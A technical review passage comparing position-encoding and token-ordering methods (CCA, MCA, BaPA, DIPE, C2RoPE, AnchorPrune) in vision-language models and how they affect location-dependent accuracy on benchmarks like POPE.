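The most useful comparison is between MCA and its reversed version, which numbers the tokens outwards from the centre. Both have 23 ids, so the greatest distance to the question is the same, but reversed MCA was 5.3 points less accurate on POPE and produced many more captions with invented objects. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on which part of the image is closest to the question, not just on how short the distances are. Zhao and colleagues give a single score for each version, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from chance variation in training.

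The two numberings that put the centre of the image closest to the question did best. One possible reason is that photographs, including the COCO photographs in POPE, usually have their objects near the centre. A method that favoured the centre could then raise average accuracy while making accuracy less even across positions.

Suppose 60 per cent of the objects in a test are in the middle of the image. If a new numbering raises the hit rate by 8 points there and lowers it by 4 points elsewhere, the average rises by 3.2 points, but the hit rate in the middle rises by 12 points relative to the rest of the image.

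The higher scores could also have another explanation. The mask changes along with the ids, so the central tokens also have the most context in CCA and MCA, which might help the model interpret the whole scene. Sorting the existing POPE answers by the positions of the labelled objects would be an easy first check. The pasted-object test would give clearer evidence because the same objects appear at all 144 positions. If favouring the centre explains the higher scores, CCA and MCA should do best on objects in the middle, and reversed MCA should do best on objects in the corners.

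### One id for all image tokens

In the first version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues proposed Balanced Position Assignment (BaPA), which gives all N image tokens the same id:

$$p_1 = p_2 = \dots = p_N$$

Every image token is then equally far from any given question token. The distances between image tokens are all zero, so RoPE has no effect on how they attend to each other. The attention mask doesn't change, so in a model with a causal mask the top-left token still can't attend to later image tokens.

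BaPA therefore isolates the effect of the position code better than CCA or MCA, which change the mask as well. Zhu and colleagues also applied BaPA without retraining, so differences between training runs can't affect the comparison.

The effect on the nine-picture test varied widely by model. Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy rose from 65 to 96 per cent and was almost the same in every cell. Gemma3-12B also improved, but its accuracy was still lowest in the right column. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly worse.

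The first of these results could mean that the position code caused nearly all of Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT's location gap, because BaPA did not change the mask. That would contradict the revised version of the paper, which attributes the gap to the mask. But the correct answer in this test is always yes, so the result could also occur if BaPA made the model say yes more often.

If BaPA only made the model more inclined to answer yes, by the same amount on the z scale in every cell, raising the average from 65 to 96 per cent would require a shift of roughly 1.4. That shift alone would shrink the gap between the best and worst cells from 22 points to about 5. Most of the apparent improvement in evenness could therefore occur without any change in how well the model recognises the pictures.

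A gap well below 5 points could mean that BaPA removed an effect of position, or that the model started answering yes almost regardless of the image. Only tests on grids without a matching picture could show which.

BaPA also brings the image closer to the question, in addition to making the distances equal. LLaVA-NeXT models can have up to 2,880 image tokens, so the first ones may be thousands of places from the question. If the question starts at the next number after the shared id, every image token is one place from its start. The model might then attend more to the whole image, which could raise accuracy at every position.

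Researchers could separate the two effects by choosing a different shared id. In a model with 576 image tokens, they could give every image token the id of the 288th and leave the question's ids unchanged. All the image tokens would then be equally far from the question, and their average distance from it would stay about the same. If accuracy became more even without rising much, equal distances would be the likely reason.

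The difference in distance may also explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B didn't benefit. Its row and column ids already keep the whole image close to the question, so it had less to gain from shorter distances. It had also learned to use those ids, and BaPA removed them without retraining the model.

For other benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues did let the models adapt, fine-tuning most of them on 10,000 examples and retraining LLaVA-1.5 from scratch in two stages. The results were mixed, and because they are averages, little can be inferred from them about the effect of location.

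### What a model loses when the ids don't show the layout

In raster order, the ids encode each token's place in the image. CCA removes much of this information. All 92 tokens in the outer ring of LLaVA-1.5's grid have the same id and can attend to the same tokens, so swapping any two would leave the model's answer unchanged. The language model can tell the left edge from the right edge only if the vision encoder's vectors differ between them.

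The vectors seem to contain enough information to answer simple questions about position. On the part of MME that tests object position, CCA scored 128.3, compared with 114.0 for the ordinary model. This fits Cui, Prakash and colleagues' argument that the encoder records where objects are. It fits less well with Schaumlöffel and colleagues' conclusion that LLaVA-1.5 relies on token order to locate objects, although training with CCA may have taught the language model to use the encoder's information instead.

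Drawing a box around an object requires much more precise information. An ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B almost completely lost this ability when Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled its tokens. Neither Xing and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report a box-drawing score, so CCA and MCA could have made models worse at locating objects exactly, even while making them better at identifying what is in an image.

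Renumbering might also make models worse at reading text. If a sign runs along the top edge of an image, CCA gives all the sign's tokens the same id, so the ids don't show the order of the letters. With MCA, the ids rise towards the middle of the line and then fall, so the start and end of the line have the same ids.

Of nine general test scores, only TextVQA fell with CCA, from 58.2 to 57.8 per cent. This 0.4-point drop is too small to establish any harm, because scores for the same method differ by much more between papers. On VizWiz, for example, CCA scored 57.6 per cent in the original paper and 53.7 per cent in the MCA paper. Zhao and colleagues list TextVQA among the benchmarks they used for MCA but give no score for it.

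### Keeping the layout but fixing the distance to the text

DIPE, the position code by Chen and colleagues, changes the position ids only for attention between text and image, so image tokens keep their normal ids when they attend to each other. The model calculates attention within each kind of token separately from attention between the two kinds, then merges the results.

DIPE helped most on object questions when 8,000 tokens of unrelated text separated the image from the question. These are the POPE scores in per cent:

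| Position code | Without DIPE | With DIPE |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | 78.5 | 81.4 |
| M-RoPE | 74.5 | 85.6 |
| Interleaved M-RoPE | 75.1 | 83.7 |

These gains don't imply a smaller location gap, because with DIPE the top of the image is still further from the question than the bottom.

A combination of DIPE and BaPA could make these distances equal without removing the layout. Image tokens would use their normal ids with each other, but all of them would have the same id whenever a text token attended to them:

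$$D_{ij} = \begin{cases} p_j - p_i & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are both image tokens} \\ \text{constant} & \text{if } i \text{ is a text token and } j \text{ an image token} \end{cases}$$

This would require two versions of each image key, one for each purpose, so it would use more memory than DIPE. But if unequal distances to the question cause the location gap, a model trained this way should have a smaller gap, and it could still use the ids to identify neighboring patches.

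Chen and colleagues also mention Circle-RoPE, which places the image tokens' ids on a ring. If the line of text ids runs through the middle of the ring, at right angles to it, each text token is the same straight-line distance from every image token. But each id is made up of several numbers, and RoPE rotates different pairs of coordinates by the difference in each number separately, not by the straight-line distance. Two image tokens on the ring can therefore still receive different amounts of attention.

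Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *C2RoPE*, adapted these ideas to LLaVA-3D, a model that answers questions about three-dimensional scenes from several views. Each image token's id combines its raster number m with its horizontal and vertical coordinates x and y, counted from the centre of the image. A new mask depends on the Chebyshev distance from the centre,

$$\max(|x|,\,|y|)$$

which divides the image into the same square rings as CCA. Unlike CCA, C2RoPE keeps the information that distinguishes left from right and top from bottom. But it also keeps the raster number, so part of the position code still puts the top of the image further from the question.

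Exact-match accuracy on ScanQA, a set of questions about indoor scenes, rose from 27.0 to 31.3 per cent. On ScanRefer, where the model must find a described object, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points on the looser measure and 0.2 on the stricter one. None of these scores measures how accuracy varies within an image.

Ye and colleagues' own attention measurements also only partly fit the decay explanation. The output tokens attended strongly to the last image tokens, as decay would predict, but also to the first ones. Ye and colleagues interpret the first image tokens as attention sinks, which absorb attention that isn't useful elsewhere. Renumbering tokens to counteract steady decay wouldn't necessarily correct this pattern.

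### Learned orders and discarded tokens

A model can also learn an order that depends on the image. The encoder in DeepSeek-OCR 2 rearranges visual information according to its content before the language model receives it. This suits documents, which people may read one column at a time, whereas raster order jumps between columns on every row.

With a learned order, moving an object within the image wouldn't necessarily change its place in the sequence. That could reduce an accuracy gap between locations caused by raster order. But the encoder might learn to put headings or central objects first, and the gap would then depend on what the image contains. Average scores on documents can't distinguish these outcomes. A better test would move the same paragraph around a page and record its place in the sequence and the number of reading errors.

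Models trained on raster order may depend on it even after most tokens are removed. Oh and Kim's method, AnchorPrune, selects the tokens most relevant to the question, then adds others that contribute new information. It picks tokens out of order but restores their original order before passing them to the language model. Restoring the order reportedly helped with reading text, which would make sense because a line of text is hard to read with its parts out of order. This result would be a reason to retrain a model after reordering its tokens, but not evidence that raster order makes accuracy more even.

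AnchorPrune's results also show that POPE scores depend little on most of the image tokens. Removing 94 per cent of them, which left 32 of 576, lowered LLaVA-1.5's POPE score from 85.8 to 85.3 and its TextVQA score from 58.3 to 54.2. A small change in POPE score after renumbering the tokens is therefore weak evidence about the effect of an object's location.

Discarding tokens could create a location gap. For LLaVA-1.5, AnchorPrune chooses the additional tokens partly by how much attention CLIP's class token gives them. Chew and colleagues found that CLIP's summaries of images favour central objects, so AnchorPrune might discard more of the tokens that represent objects near the edges. Counting how often it keeps the token at each grid position would show whether this happens.
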